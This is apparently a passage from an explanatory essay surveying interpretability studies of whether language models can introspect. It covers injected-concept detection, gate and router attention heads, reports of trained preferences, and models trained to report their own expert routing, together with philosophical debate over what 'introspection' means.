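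Macar and colleagues also found that the model could detect many more injections than it normally reported. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. They then trained a single extra vector on examples of injections and ordinary trials, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. This training did reward correct reports, so on a teleosemantic theory, the case that the mechanism represents injections is stronger after training than before.

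### Finding where a change happened

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder task. The prompt contained ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of its response, so the model could not infer the answer from words it had already written.

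| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The scores are for concepts the researchers had already selected because models located them well. Llama also often reported an injection when there was none.

Two groups of attention heads produced the answers. *Gate heads* affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer helped select the position. When Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the word from the router heads' run. When they restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the model tended to say "none" even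 though the router heads still carried information about a position.

The self-report depends on where the change occurred, so it is more than a general alarm. But a building's fire panel can also show which room has smoke without representing the smoke as anything in particular.

The model could also be representing the *word* as odd, rather than its own processing of the word. This is less likely because accuracy stayed low in a control where the researchers put the concept words into the list and injected nothing. But an injected vector might make a word seem odd in a way that no replacement word would, so the control does not settle whether the model represents an event in the text or in itself.

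Zou and colleagues argue that detecting anomalies can be a form of introspection. They say a model meets Lindsey's criteria for introspection if it detects a change in its own activations and its report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. Singh and colleagues also require evidence of a separate second-order process. The gate and router heads are separable parts of the reporting mechanism, but it is unclear whether either represents another state *as* a state of the model.

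### Reports about ordinary states

Injected thoughts do not occur in normal use, so even reliable detection of them might reveal little about a model's everyday reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* tests reports about preferences that a model acquired through training. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for invented clients. One was Gregor Samsa, who wanted a washing machine and gave fixed weights to features such as noise and price. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

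The model's choices became accurate much earlier in training than its reports did. At an early stage, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The researchers then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that chose equally well but reported inaccurately. They estimated how much each part of the changes made by training contributed to choosing and to reporting. These contributions were more alike across the two tasks in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks also relied most on the same layer. Accurate reports seem to draw on the information that drives the choices, which would meet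 Lindsey's grounding criterion.

But the model can use that information without representing itself. It was asked what weights Gregor would use, and it could answer by describing Gregor. Likewise, someone who has bought presents for a friend for years can describe the friend's taste without examining their own mind.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) examines states that are harder to describe in this way. Many recent models contain groups of small networks, called *experts*, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". Nothing in the text reveals the answer, and one of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a guess would almost never be right. Researchers can check the answer exactly from the model's computations. Geiping reports that models learned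 to answer such questions, and others about their next-token probabilities, without losing other abilities.

He compares this ability to *proprioception*, a person's sense of where their limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection. His definition allows any internal pathway from the state to the report. A model might therefore recompute which expert it would have chosen, in parallel with the original choice, as in self-simulation.

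Singh and colleagues preferred to test models without special training, because such training may add a mechanism for one task and reveal nothing about a general capacity. That is a good reason to distrust specially trained models as evidence of what ordinary chatbots can do. But if function helps determine content, Geiping's models are unusually good candidates for representing their own workings, because training them to report their experts correctly gives their internal states the function of tracking those experts.

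### Whether the word "introspection" still applies

The disagreement about these results is partly about what "introspection" means. Lindsey defines it functionally and does not claim that models have human-like self-awareness. Singh and colleagues object to interpreting the results as evidence that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states. They do not claim to have shown that models cannot introspect, and they accept that weaker notions of introspection, such as inferring one's own attitudes from evidence, are easier to satisfy.

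Shauli Ravfogel, one of Singh's co-authors, worries that the term may lose its meaning. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming replies that the distinction may have been overstated for humans too. For example, psychologists have found that people who seem to judge how well they have learned something by inspecting their memory may instead be relying on how familiar it feels.
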